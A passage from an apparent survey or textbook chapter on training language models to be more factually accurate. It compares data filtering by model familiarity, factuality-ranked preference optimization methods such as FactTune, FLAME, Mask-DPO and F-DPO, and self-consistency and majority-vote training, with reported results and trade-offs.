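If familiarity matters this much, a model's own writing might be better training material than an encyclopedia, even with some errors in it. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, tested this with three chat models: Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The models wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The researchers prepared the training texts as follows:

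1. For each subject, they took the Wikipedia text and ten texts that the model had written itself.
2. A program split each text into atomic claims.
3. One of two filters removed doubtful claims. The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, found that the Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It predicted from a middle layer whether each claim was true.
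4. Another model merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, a refusal took the paragraph's place.

The probe removed more claims than the external filter. To keep the difference in length from affecting the result, Newman and colleagues cut every version of a training text to the number of claims left in the version with the fewest.

Training a model on its own text, filtered by its own probe, gave the highest share of supported claims for all three models in all three domains. The researchers call this method epistemic training. It beat the external filter by up to about 8 points, but by only 0.1 for Llama 2's plot summaries. Training on Wikipedia text sometimes lowered the share of supported claims, as in Llama 2's plot summaries, where it fell from 47.4% to 25.8%.

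The probe worked better even though it let more errors into the training data. Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims the probe kept for Mistral's biographies, while the external filter by definition kept only supported ones. Newman and colleagues think that a claim unfamiliar to the model does more harm than a familiar but false one. The probe also tended to keep shorter, vaguer claims. For George Washington, it kept "He was taught the classics", while the external filter kept "Washington was born at Popes Creek Landing". Some of the gain may come from saying less specific things, which counting claims can't detect because both of these count as one claim.

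Developers use the probe's estimates of truth only to build the training data, but the probe needs labelled examples. Newman and colleagues trained it on claims about 250 people, 151 plots or 199 medical terms, with labels from MiniCheck. MiniCheck also scored the finished models, so an independent evaluation would give better evidence. The probe for Llama 2 failed outright, rejecting every claim in the Wikipedia biographies and leaving nothing to train on.

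Training in one domain helped in others, though less than training in those domains directly. The share of supported claims in Mistral's explanations of medical terms rose from 34.6% to 53.6% after epistemic training on biographies, and to 68.8% after training on medical terms.

### What the higher accuracy costs

Mistral's biographies show how much information the training removed. The last two columns are the average number of claims multiplied by the share of prompts answered and by the share of claims supported or unsupported. These figures are approximate because a product of averages isn't the average of the products. Some unsupported claims may also be true but missing from Wikipedia.

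| Training text | Supported claims, as a share of all claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions | Supported claims per prompt | Unsupported claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
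| Own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Epistemic training removed nearly all the unsupported claims, but also more than two thirds of the supported ones, about 13 per biography. This is much better for a reader who wants a few reliable facts, but not for one who plans to check everything.

The answers are short partly because the researchers shortened every training text to make the comparison fair. A developer who kept all the claims that passed the filter might lose less detail. Since the random filter's texts were shortened too, it is a better baseline for the probe than the model before fine-tuning. Keeping claims at random raised the supported share from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the total gain. Choosing claims with the probe instead of at random cut unsupported claims from 4.2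 to 1.7 per prompt and slightly increased supported claims.

### Testing whether the model can recall a claim

A developer can also test familiarity by asking the model questions, without reading its activations. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 3,468 training conversations for Qwen3-4B. In the paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, a second model splits each human-written answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradiction. About 79% of the tested claims passed. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

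They tested the results on biographies of 500 people. The published percentages imply the approximate numbers of unsupported claims.

| Training text | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Model's own answers, unfiltered | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Model's own answers, filtered by Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Human-written answers, only claims the model finds probable | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
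| Human-written answers, only claims the model can recall | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Training the model on its own answers brought no benefit unless they were filtered. Recall Rewrite removed the most errors, but the model then refused half the requests. Almost all of these refusals concerned people the model had made false claims about after ordinary fine-tuning. On a second test, though, it also refused some questions about well-known subjects. Keeping only claims to which the model gave a high probability removed about a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any of the supported ones. This may be the better choice for an application that has to give full answers.

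### Changing the training instead of the text

When a developer needs the model to learn new facts, or sorting the data is impractical, self-distillation can reduce forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its probabilities away from the copy's. It learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. If new facts aren't needed, updating only the attention weights is simpler. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts.

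The order of the training data matters too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on facts about invented people, including some facts the models had already learned. When known facts made up 20% of the training data and came at the end, accuracy on other known facts was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well.

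PRISM, a method from Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, instead lowers the model's confidence in doubtful words during fine-tuning. A program marks the words in each training answer that state facts, and gives each sentence a risk score for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits its risk. Training then minimizes:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ × average of α × [−log(1 − p)]

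Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next word of the training answer, and α is larger for riskier facts and zero for all other words. The bracketed penalty is 0.7 when p is 50% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so it mainly affects confident predictions. It applies only if the word is the model's most probable next word and would still be after the correction.

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were small. The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-4B, the average fell slightly when λ was 0.01 or 0.5 and rose slightly when it was 0.1 or 1, so its gain may be due to chance. Two of the tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third measured agreement with a supplied text, so they give little evidence about recall from memory.

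### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but unfamiliar facts also harmed a model with 32 billion. Dang and colleagues replaced all the training facts of one type, such as people's universities, with unknown ones. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by 81% of its original value for Qwen3-8B and by 74% for Qwen2.5-32B. They didn't test models with 70 billion parameters or more. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also matched fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

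Ordinary training data may do less damage than these deliberately extreme mixtures. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points. With self-distillation, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The principle probably applies to current models, but different text will be familiar to them. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested, so filtering an encyclopedia article for such a model would remove little. A company's internal records would still be unfamiliar. A dataset sorted for one model therefore needs sorting again for another. Anyone who can query a model can test its recall, but probes require the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their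 models rarely share.

### Sorting a dataset

The following procedure combines the parts that worked best in these studies. Nobody has tested the whole combination.

1. Split each training answer into atomic claims. Set aside those that need no knowledge or merely repeat the prompt.
2. Check the remaining claims against a reliable source and delete the false ones. A recall test can't do this, because a model may consistently recall a misconception.
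3. Ask the model about each claim before any fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues used ten answers per claim. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 per fact, which is more precise but expensive.
4. Keep the claims that the model recalls always or sometimes. Dropping the partly known ones would remove the most useful category in Gekhman's experiment.
5. Delete the claims that the model never recalls. If nothing useful remains, replace the answer with "I don't know", and check afterwards how many questions the model declines. If users need the missing facts, supply them in a document when the model answers, or train with self-distillation.
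6. Count known and unknown claims for each type of fact, such as birth dates or universities. Dang and colleagues found that even a small number of unknown facts did serious harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type.
7. Put some known facts at the end of the training data. Stop training when accuracy on a separate set of known facts begins to fall.
8. Train a second copy on answers from which a program has deleted the same number of claims at random. If the sorted data doesn't beat this control, the improvement came from shorter answers.

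## Training on pairs of answers ranked by factual accuracy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one ranked better than the other. If the answers are ranked by factual accuracy, training makes the more accurate answer more likely relative to the less accurate one. A model can write both answers and a program can rank them, so nobody has to check facts by hand. Most work of this kind builds on the procedure that Tian and colleagues published in 2023.

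### Building the pairs

Tian and colleagues trained Llama 1 and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, to write short biographies and answer medical questions. They built the biography data as follows:

1. Choose well-known people who have Wikipedia articles. They used 296 people for training and 59 others for testing.
2. Sample ten biographies of each person at a temperature of 1.
3. Have GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims.
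4. Score each claim for truth, and average the scores to rate the whole biography.
5. Compare every two biographies of the same person. The one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer, and ties drop out.
6. Fine-tune the model on all the sampled biographies, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies of one person form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 296 people give at most 13,320 pairs. The medical data is about the same size, with six questions about each of 150 conditions. Each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs, so the 900 questions give at most 13,500 pairs.

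### Two ways to score a claim

FactTune-FS scores claims with FActScore, using a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking to compare each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. Training requires a reliable reference text for every topic in the data, but the finished model can be used without one.

FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") scores claims without a reference. GPT-3.5 writes a question for each claim, and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. A program then groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the", and the score is the share of answers in the largest group. The questions have to be precise. If a question asked only what Yo-Yo Ma plays, the answers might be split between the cello and basketball, and the score would be low even if the model consistently answered "the cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

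This score doesn't depend on whether the claim agrees with the largest group. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim still scores 90%. FactTune-MC therefore favours biographies that stick to subjects the model is confident about, which isn't quite the same as favouring true claims. The two usually coincide, because a model that answers "cello" so consistently will rarely write "flute".

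FactTune-MC learns from a confidence measure that is absent when the model is in use.

The trained model's accuracy depends on how the answers are scored. In a comparison with 12 answers per question, 84% of the claims in biographies were correct when the program scored atomic claims, but only 69% when it scored just the names and dates it found in the text. The 84% fell to 79% when GPT-3.5 grouped the answers by meaning instead of simple word matching. Tian and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 made grouping errors in both directions, which added noise to the ranking, whereas word matching erred in only one direction.

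### Results of the original method

Tian and colleagues also tested two methods that intervene while the model writes. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares the next-word probabilities at a model's final layer with those at an earlier one, and favours words whose probability has risen between them. For the capital of Washington state, for example, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the later ones. Inference-time intervention shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with true statements. Probes find that direction from labelled claims, which here came from FActScore.

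The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer.

| Method | Llama 1, biographies | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 1, medical | Llama 2, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.8 correct, 12.2 wrong | 12.2 correct, 5.2 wrong | 10.8 correct, 6.3 wrong | 11.8 correct, 6.8 wrong |
| DoLa | 11.8 correct, 3.8 wrong | 13.4 correct, 5.8 wrong | 8.0 correct, 5.9 wrong | 9.7 correct, 4.4 wrong |
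| Inference-time intervention | 11.7 correct, 6.7 wrong | 18.5 correct, 5.8 wrong | 8.9 correct, 5.2 wrong | 11.0 correct, 4.1 wrong |
| FactTune-FS | 14.8 correct, 3.8 wrong | 17.1 correct, 2.0 wrong | 10.9 correct, 4.5 wrong | 12.5 correct, 3.5 wrong |
| FactTune-MC | 10.6 correct, 2.9 wrong | 11.3 correct, 2.1 wrong | 12.3 correct, 6.9 wrong | 11.4 correct, 4.8 wrong |

FactTune-FS was the only method that both added correct claims and removed wrong ones, and it did so in all four tests. In biographies, FactTune-MC left fewer wrong claims than FactTune-FS for Llama 1 and about as many for Llama 2, but it also removed some correct ones.

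FactTune-MC did not reduce errors in Llama 1's medical answers. Wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9. Correct claims rose too, so the share of correct claims hardly changed (63% before, 64% after). One possible reason is that medical questions often have several right answers. When asked for a symptom of stroke, a model may reply "slurred speech" in some samples and "weakness in one arm" in others. The largest group of matching answers is then small even though every answer is right.

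The training also helped Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through ordinary preference training. Wrong claims in its biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.1 with FactTune-FS and to 4.8 with FactTune-MC, and correct claims rose slightly. Its medical answers changed little. Adding DoLa to FactTune-FS raised the share of correct claims in three of four tests, but lowered it from 90% to 87% in Llama 2's biographies.

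### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A model may be better at judging a claim than at producing the right answer. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the model directly whether each claim was true or false, instead of using the 20 repeated answers. They scored each claim by the probability the model gave to "true".

Models were overconfident when judging answers, so the researchers first trained them for the task. They collected a model's answers to about 82,000 prompts, compared these with the known right answers, and trained the model to predict whether each answer was right. The trained model judges answers without an outside source, but its training relied on one for the known right answers.

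With this judge, the share of supported claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies rose from 40.5% to 46.5%, compared with 42.7% when the judge had no special training. The biographies also grew longer, with correct claims rising from 8.8 to 12.1 per biography and wrong ones from 12.7 to 14.4. Llama 1 did better, with wrong claims falling from 16.9 to 13.5 and correct ones rising from 7.7 to 8.5.

Zhang and colleagues also reran FactTune-MC, and wrong claims increased for both models. They had far fewer training prompts than Tian and colleagues, which they think may explain why the results differed. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that asking directly works better than resampling when training data is plentiful.

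A model's judgement is least useful where it shares a popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, the judge scored the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% of the time even after training, where guessing would achieve 50%. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it did so 85% of the time.

### Keeping the model useful for other tasks

Training an assistant to write stories, explain ideas and follow detailed instructions can conflict with training it to be accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on pairs ranked by how well each answer followed the instruction. Wrong claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography, because this ranking favours long, detailed answers. Training on pairs ranked only by accuracy lowered wrong claims to 23.9, but an automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those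 of the instruction-trained model in only 41% of head-to-head comparisons on general instructions.

FLAME combines the two rankings. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns from its own answers to factual instructions and from human answers to the rest. It then writes several new answers to each instruction, which form two sets of pairs:

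- For every instruction, the model itself ranks the answers by how well they follow it.
- For factual instructions, a program also ranks them by the share of claims that retrieved documents support. It discards a pair if one answer follows the instruction much better than the other, so that accuracy doesn't win at the expense of usefulness.

The final model made 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, compared with 24.6 correct and 35.0 wrong after ordinary training. On general instructions, the judge preferred its answers about half the time (51%). The share of correct claims also rose by 6 to 7 points on two other sets of factual questions.

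When Lin and colleagues built accuracy pairs from all instructions, including requests for fiction, instead of sorting the instructions first, the share of correct claims rose a little further, but the judge preferred the model's answers only 47% of the time. A more elaborate filter, which skipped sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course", made so many mistakes that accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.9%.

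### Training on the right sentences

The preferred answer in a pair usually contains some errors, and the rejected answer usually contains some facts. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of everything in the rejected one. In March 2025, Gu, Zhang and colleagues published *Mask-DPO*, which trains on only part of each answer. A program called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence as correct or wrong. For each question, the sampled answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one.

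The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its sentences, so it is easy to leave some of them out:

loss = −average of log σ( β × M⁺ − β × M⁻ )

Here M⁺ is the change in the total log probability of the preferred answer's correct sentences since training began, and M⁻ is the corresponding change for the rejected answer's wrong sentences. If the preferred answer has four correct sentences and one wrong one, ordinary DPO reinforces all five, while Mask-DPO reinforces only the four correct ones.

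Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of correct sentences, as measured by ANAH-v2, rose from 49% to 78% with masking, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO with the same labelling program. The masked version also retained more information, with 548 correct and 161 wrong sentences in total, compared with 447 and 206 without the mask.

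### Using only answers the model could have written

Training a model to prefer answers written with retrieved documents can make it less accurate when it writes without them. Lin and colleagues found that documents raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies from 39% to 55%. But after they trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents to the unaided ones, only 24% of the claims it made without documents were correct, and it made 34.9 wrong claims per biography. When they instead trained it on unaided biographies ranked against each other, 42% of its claims were correct and it made 20.7 wrong claims per biography.

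Gu and colleagues saw the same failure. When only the preferred answers drew on a reference document, the model's share of correct sentences fell from 49% to 39%, and its answers became more than twice as long. The preferred answers were full of details that the model could not have recalled, so it probably learned to supply details whether or not it knew them. Unfamiliar facts do similar harm in supervised fine-tuning.

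Training a model on another model's answers also works much less well than training it on its own. Llama 3.1 8B reached 59% with pairs written by InternLM2-7B, compared with 78% with its own pairs. The original FactTune experiments may therefore have understated the possible gains for Llama 2, since its training answers came from Llama 1.

### Correcting existing preference data

Developers already have large collections of answer pairs that people or models have ranked for general quality, but these rankings sometimes place a confident wrong answer above a plain correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) adapted such a collection in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. Their method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps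 their ranking. A model also rewrites correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, which creates more pairs that differ in accuracy. The final set has 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of which pair a factual answer with a hallucinated one.

For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO also adds a margin, λ, to the loss:

loss = −average of log σ( β × (m − λ) )

Here m is the change in the log probability of the better answer minus the change in that of the worse one. The strength of a pair's effect on the model is proportional to one minus the value of σ. If β is 0.1, this strength starts at 0.5 in ordinary DPO, where λ is zero, and falls to 0.007 by the time m reaches 50. With λ at 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, it starts at almost 1 and is still 0.993 when m is 50. Training therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

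The experiments covered seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers out of ten, and the hallucination rate here is the share that scored below five. Ordinary DPO on the uncorrected ranking raised this rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO raised it only in Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%, and lowered it in the other six. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 42% to 8%. Most of the reduction came from the margin. The rate was 30% with ordinary DPO, 28% with swapping alone and 15% with the margin alone.

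These results come from test questions in the same collection as the training data. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions, the hallucination rate fell in four models and rose in three. Qwen3-8B improved the most in the main test, but its rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24. The AlpacaEval rates were already low, which left little room for improvement, but the result does not support the idea that F-DPO made Qwen3-8B more accurate in general.

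### Requiring two scorers to agree

No automatic scorer is fully reliable, but two scorers that work differently may make different mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, May 2026) concerns faithfulness to a source document, not truth in a closed-book test, though multiple scorers could be used for either.

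A model writes two summaries of a document. One program scores them by how similar their meaning is to the source's, and another by whether the source implies what they state. A pair enters the training set only if both programs score the same summary higher. This rule removed 27% to 37% of pairs, and it avoids having to decide how to weight the two scores.

On a set of news articles, BART, an older and much smaller model, improved from 61.9 to 86.6 as scored by a third program, AlignScore. Newer models had less room to improve, with Llama 3.2 3B going from 86.1 to 88.7 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 82.5 to 83.2. Removing the disputed pairs improved the score in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, data and sampling method.

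The choice of which summaries to pair also mattered. Ye and colleagues paired either the two most probable summaries, or the most probable summary and one the model built by always choosing the most likely next word. The summaries in such pairs often differ by only a few words, so the model can't lower its loss just by changing its style. When they paired the most probable summary with a random sample, BART scored 72.0 instead of 86.6.

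### Learning the scorer's faults

A model trained on a scorer's rankings also learns from the scorer's mistakes. The main sign of this is that the model improves much more according to that scorer than according to another. Mask-DPO, for example, gained 28 points on ANAH-v2, the scorer used in its training, but its FActScore on the same answers rose only from 19% to 26%. By FActScore's count, the answers contained fewer wrong claims than before, but no more correct ones.

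Part of this gap comes from FActScore, which counts a true claim as wrong if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Gu and colleagues also point out that Mask-DPO ranks first under both scorers. This is fair evidence that the improvement is real, though its size is much less certain.

Tian and colleagues asked people to check answers that Llama 1 gave before and after training with FactTune-FS. The checkers had the relevant Wikipedia article and counted the errors in each answer.

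| Share of correct claims | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human checkers | 58% | 85% | 26 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 67% | 92% | 25 points |
| Medical answers, human checkers | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53% | 81% | 27 points |

The automatic score was about right for biographies, but it overstated the medical gain by half. The checkers also relied on Wikipedia, so they would not have noticed errors in its articles.

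In F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so a flaw in its judgment would affect both and be hard to detect. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they reflected more than accuracy. In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini rated the reply that complied 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and rated a refusal 9. Some of F-DPO's measured gain may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

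### Shorter answers and flatter style

Leaving out doubtful claims is often the easiest way to raise the share of correct ones. On biographies, which were not in its training data, Mask-DPO cut wrong claims from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The same model trained with FactTune made 15.9 correct claims and 24.0 wrong ones per answer. The shares of correct claims were almost equal, at 39% for Mask-DPO and 38% for FactTune, so a developer who compared only the percentages would miss that FactTune's answers were substantially more detailed.

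Shorter answers are sometimes the right outcome. When Lin and colleagues compared biographies of the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, the model with ordinary preference training wrote a long one with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. It would be a worse sign if answers became uniformly shorter for famous and obscure subjects, because that would mean the model had learned to be brief regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

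Training for factual accuracy can change the style of answers without changing their length. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS answers as less conversational than those from plain fine-tuning on 78% of questions for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. The FactTune-FS sentences were simpler and more direct, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. The percentage of correct claims doesn't reflect the order of the claims.

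Ye and colleagues found a similar drawback in summaries. When GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, it preferred their summaries to those from plain fine-tuning in only one of eight comparisons. The reasons it gave were that the other summaries were more detailed and theirs more abstract. GPT-4o-mini may have undervalued accuracy, but a user who wanted those details might well prefer the same summaries it did.

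### Transfer to new topics

The benefits extend to topics outside the training data, but mostly to related ones. Gu and colleagues divided their training topics into halves nearer to and farther from the test topics, using Llama 3.1's internal representations to measure distance. Training on the nearer half gave a score of 73%, compared with 69% for the farther half. Two random halves differed by only half a point. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers measured distance with another model's representations, so topics that a person or another model would treat as related may not be close in the representations of the model being trained.

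For the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better than asking more questions about each one. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65%. A developer with a limited budget for scoring should therefore spread the questions across many topics.

Gu and colleagues believe that the training changes how a model organizes its knowledge, not just which answers it tends to choose. Their evidence is that the trained model still scored higher when ANAH-v2 picked the best of many answers to each question (94% after training and 81% before, with 256 answers per question). But ANAH-v2 had also supplied the training labels, and a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful sentences could show the same advantage. Short questions about facts the model previously got wrong could separate the two explanations, because leaving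 out a sentence can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

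## Training a model to agree with itself

If a model gives two different birthplaces for the same person, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can detect the conflict without knowing where the person was born. Consistency training uses such conflicts to adjust the model's weights so that its answers to related questions agree, in the hope that they will agree on the truth. It doesn't need reference texts or correct answers, so it can cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't. But the answers can also agree on something false, and training them to agree then makes the error harder to notice.

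### Scoring sets of answers

Most training judges each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging sets of answers to related prompts as well. A function φ compares the answers y₁ to yₙ that a model gives to the prompts x₁ to xₙ. Its value is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. In one version of the method, training minimizes:

loss = ordinary training loss − λ × average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

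If 30% of the sets contain a conflict, the average of φ is −0.3, and with λ at 0.5 this adds 0.15 to the loss.

Each use of the method needs a rule for which prompts are related and a rule for how their answers should match. For example, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "Which author wrote the novel *Middlemarch*?" are paraphrases, so they should get the same answer. The pair scores −1 if the model answers "George Eliot" to one and "Jane Austen" to the other. It scores 0 if both answers are "George Eliot", which is correct, but also if both are "Jane Austen" or both are "I don't know".

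The ordinary loss is there to rule out trivial solutions. A model could remove every conflict by refusing all questions or giving vague answers, but it would then do badly on its ordinary training examples. This protects against refusals much better than against a consistent false answer, such as that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, which raises the ordinary loss only if those examples bear on who wrote the book.

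When two statements contradict each other, the rule is instead that the model should call one true and the other false. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The example also shows a weakness of the method, because a model gets a perfect score for accepting the first statement and rejecting the second, even though the first is false (Meiji's son succeeded him in 1912). The rule is also too strict for many pairs, since two contradictory claims can both be false. It is safer to require only that the model doesn't accept both.

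One objection to training a model to agree with itself is that it only replaces the difficulty of writing correct answers with the difficulty of writing correct rules. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than producing a correct one, and that a language model can do the checking.

### Training on the majority answer

The related prompts can also be the same question asked many times. Majority voting then supplies a label for each question, as Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. Their procedure for Google's PaLM-540B has four steps:

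1. Sample 32 reasoned answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Keep every sample that reached this answer, whether or not it is right.
4. Write each of these samples in four formats, with and without reasoning and with and without worked examples, and fine-tune the model on them.

In one question, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then leaves a 20% tip. Two of three samples reach the right total of $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96, so it doesn't enter the training data.

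When answers were chosen by a vote among samples, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1% on the maths problems of GSM8K and from 90.0% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A single answer from the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as a vote among samples from the original model, so users got most of the benefit of voting without generating multiple samples.

Some wrong majority answers enter the training data, but they tend to contribute fewer examples than correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that larger majorities were more often right, and larger majorities also produce more training examples. A question contributes 120 examples if 30 samples agree on the answer, but only 32 if eight agree.

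Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also used the unpopular answers. They sampled eight answers to each maths problem and, if at least half the samples agreed, paired the most common answer with the least common one as a preference pair. Each pair's weight in the DPO loss is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, so a pair with six votes against one has a weight of 0.63, and one with four against two has a weight of 0.25. The model also wrote new problems, and a program discarded those without a clear majority answer.

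The table shows the accuracy of single answers from Llama 3 8B after two rounds of each kind of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Preference pairs ranked by votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Preference pairs ranked by the correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes were nearly as useful as correct answers here, but accuracy depended on the share of votes required for a winning answer. When Prasad and colleagues required only 10% on MATH, they had 6,700 training pairs, and the model reached 15.4% accuracy after one round. Requiring 50% left 1,800 better pairs and gave 17.4%, but requiring 70% left fewer than 700 and gave 14.8%.

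The gains also level off with further rounds of training. On GSM8K, the second round raised the accuracy of single answers by about three points, but the accuracy of an eight-sample vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1%, and a third round added little. The training mostly teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

### Repeating the vote during training

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without using their solutions. In *TTRL* (2025), a program finds the majority answer among the model's samples, then gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the rest. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same reward and recomputes the majority as the model changes. According to the paper, the signal should stay useful as long as the majority answer in every round is more accurate than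 a single sampled answer.

*TTRL* reports that a trained model can beat the majority votes that served as its labels, and come close to the result of training on the correct answers. This is possible partly because a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose that out of ten samples, three give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The label is then wrong, but those last five samples still correctly get a reward of 0.

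However, the three popular errors get a reward of 1, and the two right answers get nothing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular false answer earns rewards and wins a larger share of the vote in each round. Voting at answer time does less harm because it returns the false answer without changing the model, whereas training on the vote can stop the model from giving the true answer at all.

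Several recent papers try to keep this training from reinforcing wrong majority answers. The tool-verification paper uses an outside tool to check answers, which can overturn a false majority but means the method no longer relies on agreement alone. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rewarding an answer and also identifies some answers as wrong, because ordinary voting can amplify noise when the majority is weak. The stricter standard helps only with weak majorities, and a model may give the same wrong answer almost every time.

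### Answers, verdicts and implications

A model can also disagree with its own answer. It might say that 7 + 8 is 15, then reply "no" when asked whether that is correct. In 2023, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues had a model answer questions, asked it whether each answer was correct, and fine-tuned it only on the cases where answer and verdict agreed. For Alpaca-30B, an early open model, agreement rose from 60% to 93%, and both the answers and the verdicts became more accurate. The filter removes wrong answers that the model judges incorrect, but keeps those it judges correct.

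Deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues published in 2024, extends the comparison to what a statement implies:

1. Start with a statement, either from a trusted document or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Choose the most probable set of verdicts that contains no contradiction.
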